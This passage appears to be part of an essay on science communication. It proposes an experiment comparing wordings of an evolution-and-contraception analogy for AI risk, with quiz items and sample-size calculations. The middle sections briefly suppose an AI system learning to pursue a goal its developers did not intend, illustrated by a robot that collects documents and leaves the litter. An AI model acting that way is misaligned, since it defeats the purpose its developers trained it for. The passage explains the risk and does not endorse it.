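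The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied whether people can apply a story to a new problem. In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, they asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About a tenth of students normally thought of this. Some students first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending his army in small groups along different roads. About 30% of them solved the medical problem, and this rose to roughly 75% when the researchers hinted that the story might help.

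Many of those students had understood the story but didn't see that it applied. Likewise, someone who can retell the contraception story accurately may not think of it when reading about a misbehaving AI. Gick and Holyoak also found that students did better after comparing two stories with the same solution, which is a reason to tell the coin story alongside the contraception story.

Wording can matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave people a report on crime in an invented city. About three quarters of those who read that crime was a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read that it was a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky later found one again. So changing "evolution wanted" to "natural selection favoured" may not greatly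 change what an audience understands.

Testing people is a better way to find out whether they understood than asking them. In *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (2015), Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley found that analogies in science texts could make readers worse at judging how well they had understood each text.

### A test that a communicator could run

A simple experiment would compare two versions of the same short passage, with a computer assigning each participant to one of them at random. The causal version begins:

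> Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sex, because enjoying sex led to more surviving children. With contraception, sex often doesn't lead to children, but people still enjoy it.

The teleological version begins:

> Evolution wanted people to have more surviving children, so it made them enjoy sex. With contraception they often defeat its purpose, but still enjoy sex.

Each opening has 25 words, so neither group has more to read. Both versions then continue in the same way:

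> Many people also want children, but fewer than they could raise. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well. The system might come to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores, and keep pursuing it when conditions change.

Three multiple-choice questions can then check for the main misreadings. Each needs wrong answers besides the misreading, and an "I don't know" option, so that participants can't easily spot the right answer.

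| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the desire for sex become common? | People who had it left more surviving children, who tended to inherit it | Evolution planned for the human species to survive |
| What did modern contraception change? | People could satisfy a desire they already had without having children | People gave up their earlier goal of having as many children as possible |
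| If developers score an AI on exactly the right thing, what could still go wrong? | It could learn to pursue something else that went along with a high score | Nothing, because problems come only from badly worded instructions |

A fourth question tests whether participants can apply the idea to an AI they haven't read about. In its scenario, developers train a cleaning robot in offices where all the litter happens to be white, and reward it only for picking up litter. They then send it to an office with brown litter on the floor and white documents on the desks. Participants choose what the robot might do even if it moves and grips perfectly well. The correct answer is that it might collect the documents and leave the litter. Wrong answers include that it must collect the litter because that earned the reward, that it will rebel against its makers, and that it will fight the human cleaners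 to survive.

This question should not remind participants of the passage, because they will have no reminder when they next read about AI in the news.

#### How many people to ask

The required number of people depends mostly on how small a difference the communicator wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups, the number needed in each group is approximately

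*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions really work equally well. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 60% correct, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

That is 385 people per group, or 770 in total. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 per group, and detecting a rise from 50% to 70% about 90. A lecturer who splits a class of 72 in half could reliably detect a rise from 50% to 80%, but not a much smaller one, so finding no difference in one class is only weak evidence that there is none.

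Even with 385 people per group, the estimated difference will be imprecise. If the groups score exactly 50% and 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

The communicator should choose one question as the main measure before collecting any data, and the question about the robot is the best candidate. Testing all four questions and reporting whichever shows a difference gives four chances of a false positive. Treating the four equally and applying the simplest correction for this would raise the required sample to about 550 people per group.

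Comparing two wordings can't show that either is better than no analogy. Some people would get the robot question right through common sense. A third group of 385 could read a passage of similar length about the coin experiment, with no mention of evolution, and a fourth could read about something unrelated. If the coin group did best, speakers would have a good reason to leave evolution out.

The participants should resemble the intended audience. Readers of AI safety forums already know the answers, and machine learning researchers will have objections that most people don't. Asking some participants to explain the idea in their own words a week later would also be useful, because many people hear about a talk second-hand. People who don't know which version each participant read should mark these explanations. Multiple-choice questions alone could miss some misunderstandings, since the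 commenter who wrote about "kid-maxxers" would probably have done better on them than in free writing.

### Measuring persuasion separately

A person can understand the analogy and still reject the conclusion about AI, as Pinker may. Others may accept the conclusion for a bad reason, such as imagining that AI systems will resent their makers as rebellious humans supposedly resent their genes. A survey that asks only "How worried are you about AI?" would wrongly count only the second group as having understood the analogy.

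The experiment should therefore include separate questions about belief that match what the passage can support. "Could an AI learn a goal its developers didn't intend?" is a fair question after reading about contraception. "Will AI cause human extinction?" depends on much that the passage doesn't mention, so a large change in the answers would suggest that people had read too much into it. Half the participants should get the belief questions first, because answering the comprehension questions might itself change their minds.

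Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 385 people who read the teleological version are worried afterwards, and 80 of those 200 answer the robot question correctly. Of the 385 who read the causal version, 160 are worried, and 120 of those answer correctly. A campaigner who counts worried people would choose the teleological version, because it leaves 40 more people worried. But 120 of its worried readers can't say what the robot might do, compared with 40 for the causal version.
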